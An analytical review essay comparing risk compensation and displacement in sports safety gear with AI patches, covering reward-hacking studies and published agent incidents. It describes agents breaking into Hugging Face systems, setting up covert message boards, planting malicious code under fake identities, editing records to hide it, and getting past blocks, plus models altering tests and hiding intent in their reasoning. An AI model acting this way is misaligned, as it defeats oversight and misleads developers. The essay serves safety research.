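Amateur boxing introduced headguards at the 1984 Olympics. In 2013 the sport's international governing body banned them for elite men, arguing that they gave boxers a false sense of security, and in 2024 it extended the ban to women. Because the rules applied to everyone in a category, researchers can compare bouts before and after a rule change without worrying that more cautious boxers were the ones who chose to wear headguards.

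*The Case for Protective Headguards in Amateur Boxing* (Le, Marchant and Le, 2025) reviews the evidence, including a study by Loosemore and colleagues which found that cuts to the face increased from 60.5 to 320.4 per 1,000 hours of boxing after the 2013 headguard ban. Over the same period, the rate at which referees stopped bouts because of blows to the head fell from 57.8 to 33 per 1,000 hours, which works out to about ten extra cuts for every stoppage avoided.

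Stoppages may have dropped because boxers became more careful. Davis and colleagues compared recordings of bouts before and after the ban and found more defensive moves and more punches thrown from a distance. But boxers also threw or received more blows to the head and fewer to the body, so they were not boxing more safely in every respect.

The introduction of headguards in 1984 had roughly the opposite effect. Bianco and colleagues examined results from 1952 to 2011 and found that stoppages for cuts and other injuries fell to less than a third of their earlier rate, while stoppages for blows to the head became more common. This evidence is more convincing than a single comparison because the pattern appeared when headguards were introduced and reversed when they were removed.

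Dickinson and Rempel (2016), in *Prohibiting Headgear for Safety in Amateur Boxing*, note that in 2013 the sport also replaced computer scoring with the system professional boxing uses, in which judges award up to ten points for each round. This gave boxers a new reason to change their tactics, with or without headgear. Comparing boxing before and after 1984 is also uncertain, because the length and number of rounds changed several times over the decades, according to *Effectiveness of Protective Measures and Rules in Reducing the Incidence of Injuries*.

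A stoppage is also a poor measure of brain injury. A referee can stop a bout when the boxer has no concussion, and can miss a concussion in a boxer who stays on his feet. Some bouts that ended early because of a cut might otherwise have ended with a blow to the head, so the increase in cuts could have reduced the number of stoppages for head blows. Le and colleagues conclude that the case for the ban is weak, and they are right that nobody has shown it reduced concussions. Canada brought headguards back in 2019, largely because of the cuts.

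The same equipment can therefore have different offsets for different injuries. Headguards prevented most cuts, regardless of how they affected boxers' behavior. But if stoppages fell after the ban entirely because boxers were more careful, then riskier boxing had more than cancelled the protection headguards gave against blows to the head, an offset above 100 percent.

### How much does competition explain?

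The best reason to think competition makes protected athletes take more risks comes from comparing neck restraints with seat belts, which both help only in a crash. Drivers on ordinary roads have shown little consistent response to seat belts, but NASCAR drivers had more accidents after neck restraints became compulsory. This difference fits well with Hedlund's condition that people need a motive to change their behavior. But it could also arise because racing drivers crash far more often and so have more chances to learn how well their equipment works.

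A large offset can occur without competition. In Evans and Herman's junction experiment, better acceleration led to a 74 percent offset even though the drivers were not competing, more than twice the highest estimate for NASCAR. The size of the offset may depend as much on whether protection also helps people do what they are trying to do as on whether they are competing.

Some of the contrast between racing and recreation may arise because the racing data can reveal smaller effects. Sobel and Nesbit used two decades of races to find a 2 percent increase in reckless driving. For someone cycling at 20 kilometers an hour, a 2 percent increase in speed is 0.4 kilometers an hour, which an experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss. In the skiing study, even a 5 percent difference was not statistically significant. Recreational athletes could be compensating about as much as NASCAR drivers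 without these studies detecting it. A better test would have the same cyclists ride with and without helmets, both in training and in a race for a prize.

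## Who or what could respond to a patch in an AI system?

A patch to an AI system could change what the model does, what people who misuse it do, and how much developers and users rely on it. Displacement could occur in the model or among the people misusing it. Risk compensation could occur only among developers and users, because a model does not feel safer after a patch. Research on crime is a good guide to people who misuse AI but a weaker one to models, which lack most of the reasons burglars and drug dealers have for staying where they are. In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) got around obstacles during tests, but the published incidents do not show how common this is.

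### Three possible responses

| Who or what responds | What the patch changes | What the response would look like | Closest human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in training or during a task | Which behavior earns a high score, or which routes to the goal are open | Displacement: the model reaches the same score or goal by another route | Offenders who change their methods |
| A person trying to misuse the model | How hard it is to get harmful help from this system | Displacement: the person rewords the request or switches to another model or method | Card fraudsters who moved online, OxyContin users who switched to heroin |
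| The developer or user | How often they see the system misbehave | Risk compensation: they check less or give the system more freedom | Munich taxi drivers, drivers using adaptive cruise control |

A researcher would have to look for these responses in different places. Developers can search their own records for new misbehavior by the model, but those records will not show what happened to someone who left for a competitor's system. To detect risk compensation, developers would have to study their staff and customers, for example by measuring how much of the code the model writes they still read.

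Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, urges criminologists to study AI agents and distinguishes two ways in which groups of agents can do harm. People may design them to do it, or the harm may emerge from the agents' interactions without anyone planning it, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being instructed to collude. Research on offenders applies fairly directly when a patch obstructs a fraudster's agents, because the fraudster decides what to try next, but no person makes that decision when the harm was unplanned.

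The model itself can also respond, either during training or during a task. Training adjusts the model's weights, so a new behavior can persist. During a task the weights normally stay fixed, but an agent can try one route, record that it failed and try another.

### Agents that found another route

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyzes 18 incidents, made public between February and September 2026, in which agents broke rules or went beyond their instructions. Most happened in training or testing. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents deviant rather than criminal because crime assumes an intent that they do not attribute to machines.

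They draw on routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and no guardian able to prevent it. They treat an AI agent as the offender, a reachable computer system or an exposed password as a possible target, and the security protecting it as the guardian. Later versions of the theory add a handler, who restrains the offender, and a place manager, who controls the setting. For an AI agent, the developer acts as handler through monitoring and instructions, and whoever runs the test environment is a place manager. The theory transfers fairly well because it is not meant to explain the offender's motives.

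In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, these controls all failed: no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, an internal software repository gave the agents a way onto the internet, and Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but did not alert the on-call staff.

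Lemieux and Abouzeid describe three sequences of events as "displacement-like." One comes from this incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the original account. Agents meant to work separately had turned the repository into a message board. After their activity crashed it, OpenAI's security team closed some weaknesses and rebuilt it, which also erased the board. By July 8, agents were exchanging messages there again using a different technique. Lemieux and Abouzeid put the gap at four days, counting from the crash on July 4, but OpenAI lists the rebuilt repository and the new board under the same date.

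This is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears. The people leading the repair did not know about the board, so they were not trying to remove it. The new board began when an agent stuck on a task left a request for help and others found it. That agent may have had no information about the earlier board, in which case the same conditions produced the same behavior twice. The technique may have changed because the repair had blocked the old one. Either way, erasing the board did not stop the agents from communicating.

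The second sequence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its staff gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several identities to win approval for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

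Editing the record is closer to concealment than to displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid's three examples leave out a better case of displacement by the same agent. The agent used an anonymity network to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. This change of method exposed it, because the unusual traffic set off AISI's security alert.

The remaining sequence is the clearest, although Lemieux and Abouzeid report it secondhand from Transluce, an independent research laboratory. An agent was trying to download a public dataset from an Australian government agency when a security service blocked it. Within minutes the agent was probing the site for weaknesses, and it then got the same file from an unprotected server at the agency. The harm was small because the file was public, but a close substitute and partial coverage were both present, and these are two of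 the conditions that favor displacement in crime.

Lemieux and Abouzeid are right to recommend "displacement accounting after every countermeasure," but their reason, that displacement is predictable, is weak. In the largest review of locks, cameras and similar measures, only about a quarter of the observations showed displacement, so developers can't predict it and should check for it each time.

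To check for displacement, researchers would count both the misbehavior that the patch targeted and other misbehavior that could serve the same purpose, before and after the patch, and compare the results with those from a similar model that was not patched. The other misbehavior would correspond to the buffer area around a street. Choosing it is difficult because researchers can define a buffer area by physical distance, but they have no comparable way to tell which misbehaviors are closest to the patched one.

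### What the incidents leave out

The 18 incidents cannot show how often agents find another route. Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, and they have no cases in which similar conditions led to no misbehavior. If an agent meets an obstacle and stops, there is usually nothing to report, so reported incidents overrepresent agents that find another route.

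The AISI test is the only one of these incidents for which the total number of runs is known. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, but most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The 10 in 122 figure is not a rate of displacement, because it does not show how many agents met an obstacle or how many gave up.

Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they did not test causes either. An agent that tries one route after another might have tried the second even if the first had stayed open. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task many times with and without the obstacle. The paper also excludes misuse directed by a person, so it offers no evidence about whether such people switch to other systems.

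The public record is still growing. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that their investigation was to cover only July 7 to 13. The account of the first message board and the response to the crash therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more websites where a different group of agents had communicated, with activity before and after the period the researchers had first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding others.

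One of the researchers told Fortune that the agents "tried a variety of venues." This could describe displacement or a search of many sites at once. To tell which, we would need to know the order in which the agents used the sites and whether anyone had closed the earlier ones before the agents used the later ones.

### Why a blocked model may keep going

Offenders often stay put because they fear arrest or rivals, get tired, or depend on people and places they know. None of these reasons applies to a training procedure, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

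Suppose a coding model solves a problem properly in 30 of 100 attempts, alters the tests in 50, and writes fake solutions that just return the expected answers in the other 20. All 100 attempts get full marks until the developers start giving altered tests a score of zero. Training now strengthens both of the other behaviors, since proper and fake solutions still get the same score. If the model stopped altering tests and the other two behaviors kept their proportions, 60 attempts would be proper and 40 would be fake. The patch would be worth having, because cheating would fall from 70 percent of attempts to 40 percent. But fakes would double from 20 to 40, so displacement would undo 40 percent of the possible 50-point drop in cheating.

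Real training doesn't necessarily keep those proportions, and it can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes tries. If the model almost never writes fake answers, training may not reinforce them, much as a burglar may never consider a street he doesn't know.

Agents also lack some human reasons to stop during a task. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that an agent bears none of the consequences of its misconduct, which fall on the developer and the victim. They also describe four incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Campedelli adds that machines have no guilt or empathy, and he doubts that theories of how people learn crime from one another will apply to machines without changes.

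Agents also do not always weigh effort against reward as well as a burglar might. In the Hugging Face incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found the answer. The extra effort did not raise their scores.

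But AI agents' persistence can vary. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because they reasoned that it was unethical. In follow-up experiments at Anthropic, one model attacked much less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorized. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping safely when it can't finish a task, as OpenAI now does, whereas police have no comparable way to reward a burglar for giving up.

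### Generalization instead of uncertainty

In crime prevention, benefits spread beyond a measure's target largely because offenders, like the children on the English buses, do not know where the measure ends. A patch's benefits can spread without such uncertainty, because the same set of numbers produces the model's behavior in many situations. Training that discourages one kind of cheating may therefore discourage similar kinds.

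This applies only to patches that change the model through training. A filter or a locked file doesn't change the model's weights. It can prevent the harm it covers, but it doesn't make the model more likely to behave well elsewhere.

Generalization can also spread unwanted behavior. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and gives them tools for communicating. It believes this training led other agents, which had no such tools, to find their own ways of exchanging messages. If so, the message boards came partly from training for a legitimate purpose.

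Something like an offender's uncertainty could still matter if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. It might then behave well only in tests, as a thief might avoid a street only while police patrol it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite evidence that models can respond to such signs, though not always in the expected direction. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

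### One patch, many copies

Developers can update a model for all their customers at once, which avoids some of the partial coverage that let car thieves switch to older cars without steering locks. But the update does not reach other developers' models or copies that people have already downloaded.

Workarounds can also spread quickly. In the AISI test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Campedelli expects imitation to spread far faster and more widely among machines than among people.

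Lemieux and Abouzeid note that copies of one model may respond alike to the same situation without imitating or learning from each other. Seven hundred such agents doing the same thing are therefore much weaker evidence of a general pattern than 700 independent offenders would be.

### The people who rely on the model

Only people can feel safer after a patch and take more risks as a result. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests once it had made the July repairs, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. This shows that a repair can restore confidence too early, but resuming the tests was not in itself risk compensation, because the agents did not get more freedom than they had before the repair.

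AISI's account comes closer. Its staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. Such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. In this, the staff resembled the drivers who expected adaptive cruise control to stop the car for them. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

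But AISI also chose its permissive setup to measure the most that the models could do. Its report does not show that staff had given stricter instructions before models received alignment training, so it is hard to tell whether better-behaved models made the testers less careful or the testers had never given such instructions.

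## Does misbehavior trained out of a model return in another form?

Misbehavior that developers train out of a model can return in another form, but in the few experiments with a proper comparison, corrected models misbehaved less overall. In the most detailed of these, a model kept developing new bad habits while researchers penalized the old ones, but it finished with fewer than half as many per reply as a model trained without penalties. There is better evidence for two other problems. A correction may not work on kinds of task that the training left out, and it may teach a model to hide a fault instead of dropping it. Training against one fault also sometimes reduces others that it didn't target.

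### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose developers start to penalize a coding model for altering tests, and later find that it still cheats. Four different things could have happened.

| Outcome | What the model does after the penalty | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | It still alters tests in kinds of task that the training left out | Checks on those other kinds of task |
| Concealment | It still alters tests, but the developers' monitoring no longer catches it | A second check that does not rely on the same monitoring |
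| Displacement | It writes more fake solutions because altered tests no longer pay | Comparison with a model trained without the penalty |
| Independent growth | It writes more fake solutions, as it would have done without the penalty | The same comparison |

With persistence and concealment, the old fault is still there and the patch has at least partly failed. Displacement and independent growth both involve a different fault. A developer who watches only one model can't tell them apart, because in both cases altered tests become rarer and fake solutions more common. They differ in whether the patch caused the increase, which a control run can test. A control run is a second training run that starts from the same model and uses the same tasks for the same number of steps, but leaves out the patch. It serves the same purpose as the control area in the WDQ.

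In the earlier invented example, a penalty cut altered tests from 50 per 100 attempts to zero, but fake solutions rose from 20 to 40, so displacement seemed to undo 40 percent of the gain. Fake solutions might have become more common even without the penalty. Suppose that in a control run without it, altered tests stayed at 50 and fake solutions rose from 20 to 35. The penalty then caused only 5 of the 20 additional fakes, and displacement undid 10 percent of the gain.

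In image recognition, fixing one fault can make another worse. Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that when researchers stopped an image classifier from relying on one misleading cue, it often relied more on another. Researchers have since begun to look for similar effects in language models that learn from rewards.

### Twenty penalties in one training run

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counselor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. No program can check whether such a reply is good, so they used a reward model, a second model trained on clinical psychologists' judgments to score replies. Because a reward model only approximates those judgments, it may give extra points for features that often accompany good replies, such as a friendly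 opening. Training can then lead the language model to use those features in almost every reply.

Their method, called Dynalize, adds penalties while the training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add at most one penalty to the list each time. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every reply against the list. The reward for reply y in conversation x at step t is then:

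r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score. Each h_j is 1 if the judge finds the habit that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise, so each habit found lowers the score by half a point. This is a substantial penalty, because under the formula behind this kind of reward model, a half-point lead means a 62 percent chance that a psychologist would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

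Suppose the reward model scores one reply 1.4 and another 0.9. The first reply triggers two penalties, which cut its reward to 0.4, and the second triggers none. Training then favors replies like the second, although the reward model's scores alone would have favored the first.

Over 200 training steps, the method found 20 bad habits in the counseling model and added a penalty for each. For example, the model asked several questions at once, told patients what they had realized before the patients said so, and opened replies with filler such as "Okay, so." The method added ten of the penalties by step 87 and the other ten between steps 97 and 187. The pace hardly slowed, which is consistent with displacement, where the model replaces each habit it loses with a new one.

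The schedule could have produced the same steady stream without any displacement. The list could grow by only one penalty every five steps, so a habit present at the start might not have been penalized until step 100. Some penalties also overlap, although Baldo and colleagues added a check for duplicates. Five of the 20 concern explanations that the patient did not ask for, and these were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. Training may have altered this habit in ways that avoided each penalty, which would be a change of method. Or the habit may have survived, and the language model that wrote the penalties described it in new words. Survival is plausible because several of the most common habits persisted at a low rate until the end.

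### The same training without penalties

As a control, Baldo and colleagues also trained the same model on the reward model's score alone. They then had both models reply to 1,000 new conversations and counted how often each showed the 20 habits. More than 90 percent of the control model's replies showed at least one habit, and the average reply showed more than four. The model trained with penalties averaged fewer than two per reply.

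If the penalties had only replaced one form of misbehavior with another, the two averages would have been about equal. The control model's average almost tripled during training, which implies that it began at about 1.5. The penalized model therefore ended near where it started, so the penalties seem mainly to have stopped misbehavior from spreading.

In the penalized run, more and more replies began with "Okay" early in training, while penalties for other habits were already in force. The opening spread in the same way in the control run, from almost no replies to about 60 percent, so its growth was independent of those penalties. In the penalized run it kept spreading until a penalty covered it explicitly. Without the control run, an observer could have concluded that the model was replacing the forbidden habits with a new one.

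The count of habits is biased in favor of the penalized model, however. All 20 habits came from its own training run, so it had learned to avoid the very habits on the checklist. The count would miss any new habit not on the list. Training and the final count also used the same judge, so the model could have learned to avoid whatever this judge recognizes while keeping some of the underlying habits, which would be concealment. And because the penalties overlap, one long unrequested explanation could count several times.

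A better test is whether the replies were good by an outside standard. For counseling, Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6. They repeated the experiment with a model that wrote short stories, using a benchmark that rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
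| Counseling, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, average late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, quality rose and then fell, even though the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, the reward model's score ended slightly lower, but quality stayed close to its peak. The penalized models therefore probably had not replaced the listed habits with equally harmful unlisted ones.

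The language model that rated the counseling conversations had also written the penalties, so it might have favored replies without the penalized habits. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other language models rate the same conversations. The late advantage was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.45 originally. This answers the objection well, although the evidence would be stronger if psychologists had also rated some of the conversations.

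About half of the penalized model's overall advantage in counseling comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers natural language and the absence of repeated phrases. On clinical accuracy, it was ahead by only 0.19 points. The penalties did more to prevent formulaic language than to improve clinical skill. Each comparison also depends on a single pair of training runs, so some of the difference could be luck. But the same rise and fall appeared in the story experiment and when the counseling model trained on longer conversations with a simulated patient.

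### Repairing the reward model

If a reward model favors bad habits, developers could correct it instead of adding penalties. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of counseling replies, each with a good reply that showed none of the 20 habits and another that showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, trained a new reward model and used it to train the counselor again. Quality rose and then fell, as before, while the new reward model's score kept climbing. The method also found a new set of bad habits, mostly different from the first.

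This is the closest the study comes to showing displacement. The change in the list was probably not just luck, because the run with longer conversations used the original reward model and produced a list partly similar to the first. But the list includes only the habits the method picked out. To establish displacement, the researchers would have to show that the new habits were more common under the repaired reward model than under the original. If they were equally common under both, the repair only made them easier to notice.

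Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar repair on coding tasks. They trained one model to find ways of fooling the reward model, then used what it found to retrain the reward model. Before any training by reward, the language model Llama-3.1-8B cheated on 3.8 percent of tasks. This rose to 56.9 percent after training with the original reward model but only to 32.3 percent with the repaired one, so the repair prevented a little less than half of the increase. These rates combine different ways of cheating, such as writing expected answers into the code and manipulating the tests, so the improvement already accounts for any switching between them.

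Beigi and colleagues did better with a detector that reads the reward model's internal activity and reduces the reward for suspicious answers. With it, the model cheated on 18.4 percent of tasks. They kept the detector fixed during this training, which might have let the model learn to evade it, but they had first trained the detector against a model that was being trained to evade it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers should move beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches" and change how they train models. It recommends more detailed rewards, limits on how far training can change a model, and evaluators that developers update as the model changes. This is sensible advice, but patches and deeper changes are not clearly separate. Dynalize, for example, is both a series of small patches and an evaluator that changes with the model. It prevented a decline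 in quality that a one-time repair of the reward model did not prevent.

### When other ways to cheat stay open

Developers can also block cheating by changing the model's working environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 technical tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The original environment contained shortcuts like those in many public tests. Thaman then hardened it by limiting which files the models could see, varying file names and other details between runs, checking each step of the work, and putting the grading program out of the models' reach.

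Together, these measures cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before, so most models evidently did not need the shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps, while the honest solution took about eight. After Thaman removed the file, o3 did the work honestly.

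The 0.8 percent covers all six kinds of exploit that Thaman looked for, so any switching among them was much smaller than the direct benefit. He does not break it down by type, and part of it could be displacement. Each measure alone reduced exploits by between 20 and 42 percent, which is also evidence against wholesale switching. If a blocked model always found another way to cheat, closing one route would hardly have changed the total. Some switching is still possible. For example, a measure that blocked 60 percent of exploits would show a net reduction of 40 percent if a third of the blocked ones reappeared in another form.

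A more serious concern is that the count depends on software rules for recognizing known exploits. A model that can no longer use a familiar exploit might find one that the rules miss. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, the true rate of missed exploits could still be as high as about 6 percent, close to the rate of detected exploits before the hardening.

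Displacement is probably more likely when honest work is difficult. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, but left the same exploits available. All 13 models then used exploits more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase could be chance on its own. A model whose exploit is blocked can do the work honestly or use another exploit, and the other exploit becomes more attractive when honest work takes more steps.

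These models did not learn from the changes to their environment. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens during training, using a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model submits two files, its answer and the test that checks it. It can cheat by rewriting the test so that any answer passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

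Researchers first trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. After further training by reward, it cheated on about 96 percent of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test. When the researchers made its answers more varied, it cheated by changing the target in only about one attempt in 3,000. If developers had penalized only rewritten tests, training would have had very few changed targets to reinforce, at least at first. But a smaller model that had not seen the worked examples always cheated by changing the target, so models of this kind could use that method.

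Khalifa and colleagues penalized both ways of cheating. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned 0, and cheating earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even under the largest penalty, cheating earned more than failing. All three penalties still brought cheating below 20 percent, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. This result is encouraging, but the patch covered every known way to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a patch leaves one open.

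The researchers also tried adding a warning against cheating to every puzzle during training. With a mild warning, the model cheated less but solved only about 40 percent of the puzzles. With a stricter one, it ended up solving none. In the control run, which had no warning, the model cheated so often that it solved at most 4 percent of the puzzles legitimately. This suggests that the stricter warning mostly exposed failures that cheating had hidden, rather than causing new ones. It was still a poor patch, since removing the cheating examples before training produced almost no cheating and a success rate of about 78 percent.

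In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), models looked for profitable strategies in 72 simulated settings with rules like those of finance or health care. Whenever a model exploited a loophole, the system wrote a new rule to close it. These patches often closed only the shallow loopholes, and the models moved on to subtler ones.

This looks like displacement, but the experiment's design encouraged it. A strategy received no reward if it broke a new rule and a bonus if it beat the best earlier score, so the models had a strong incentive to keep searching for new loopholes. The experiment shows that a cycle of patches and new loopholes can continue for a long time when new loopholes are still rewarded, but it cannot show how often an ordinary patch would start one.

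### Faults that persist or become harder to see

A model can behave well in the situations its developers trained it for and still misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

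This is persistence, because the misbehavior did not change form. It remained in the kind of work that the safety training had not covered, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the patch had worked. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that helped, which fits this explanation.

Khalifa and colleagues deliberately created an even sharper split. During training, they added a few sentences telling the model that it could pass by rewriting the test, and it did so almost every time. When they removed those sentences, it almost never cheated. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction so that it does not cheat in normal use. It worked here, but because one model can cheat almost always in one context and almost never in another, a good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about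 other kinds.

The same fault can also come back after a penalty ends. In the story-writing experiment, Baldo and colleagues' method added a penalty for excessive length at step 25. The method drops a penalty once no sampled story triggers it, and it had to add this one again at step 45 when the model relapsed.

Concealment is harder to study because the usual measurements can miss it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Khalifa and colleagues summarize work by Baker and colleagues suggesting that penalizing signs of cheating in this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while still cheating.

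Measuring a model's internal activity may reveal some faults that tests of its behavior miss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. Many of the resulting models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers linked this effect to several patterns of internal activity, including one that is normally strongest in text by toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model malicious, and weakening it in the corrupted models improved their behavior.

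The pattern was already stronger when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. It was also stronger in a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. A developer who used only the test for malicious answers would have missed the change. But the researchers found the pattern by studying a fault they already knew about, and it is less clear that they could have found an unknown fault the same way.

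### Corrections that spread

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also found that the benefits of corrective training can spread to unrelated questions. They took the version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, it gave almost no malicious answers to the unrelated questions. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers malicious.

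The correction made every kind of misbehavior less common on a wider set of tests, but some kinds did not return to their original level. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. A correction from another field seems to have reduced misbehavior in general while leaving more of the original fault in place.

Wang and colleagues caution that light training of this kind may not cure every form of misalignment. The fault in their experiment was recent and artificial, created by a short course of bad examples, and that may be why it was easy to reverse. Faults that develop over long training by reward could be harder to reverse.

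Khalifa and colleagues found a similar benefit in training by reward. After training on the number puzzle, their models also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They usually did this by writing the expected answers into the code, which differs from both kinds of cheating in the puzzle. Cheating accounted for 3 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests in the original Qwen model, 38 percent after training on the puzzle without a penalty, and 15 percent after training on it with the largest penalty.

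The penalty thus prevented about two thirds of the increase in a kind of cheating that it did not target, on problems that were not part of the training. On a harder set of programming problems, the cheating rate was 3 percent with the penalty and 14 percent without it. This is good evidence that the benefit spread, because the model behind the 38 and 14 percent figures had the same training except for the penalty. The exact sizes are uncertain, because a language model decided which solutions were cheating, and its decisions agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. The penalty also applied from the start of training by reward, and it may be easier to stop a habit from spreading than to remove it from a model that has already learned to apply it widely.

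One explanation for both results is that different faults can share a cause inside the model. Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained only to cheat on code became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, agreeing with users more often at the expense of accuracy, although it was never rewarded for doing so. A detector trained on one kind of cheating also helped to suppress others. If faults share a cause, correcting one may weaken the others, and displacement is less likely than if each fault were a separate way to earn the same reward.

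How far a correction spreads also depends on how developers measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

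closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. If a method achieves 80 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53 percent, but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore could not score well by correcting a fault in one test while leaving it untouched in another.

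For all ten faults, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But the improvement did not carry over when the agents worked toward a single benchmark. This is a warning about patches, because a developer who corrects one observed misbehavior often has only one test for it. The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some of them, an agent had built training data to imitate the benchmark.

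Chen and colleagues checked whether each method also reduced the model's general ability. They tested knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the corrected model did worse than the original on any of these tests, but only when the two models' margins of error did not overlap, so a modest loss could pass.

In a separate experiment, the agents worked on all ten faults at once in two larger models and reduced them together, so developers do not have to accept more of one of these faults to reduce another. But the experiment did not test what happens to the other nine when developers correct only one, which is how they would normally apply a patch. Researchers could measure that by correcting each fault separately and testing every corrected model for all ten, alongside a model that received the same amount of training without a correction.

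## Do people who misuse AI switch to other models or methods?

Some people who misuse AI switch to other models or methods when a safeguard blocks them, but it is unclear how many. Switching is easy because other models are easy to access and some have much weaker safeguards. Once the tricks for getting around commercial safeguards stopped working for long, people on cybercrime forums turned to discussing models they could run on their own computers. A Chinese influence operation went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. But safeguards seem to hold back people with less skill or determination.

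### The opportunity to switch

Most of the conditions that favor displacement in crime are also present in AI misuse. A person refused by one chatbot knows at once that a safeguard has blocked him and can try the same request on another within seconds. Coverage is partial because each developer chooses its own safeguards. The strength of people's motives varies more. A professional scammer needs money every week, while someone who wants to embarrass a colleague with a fake picture may lose interest if the first attempt fails.

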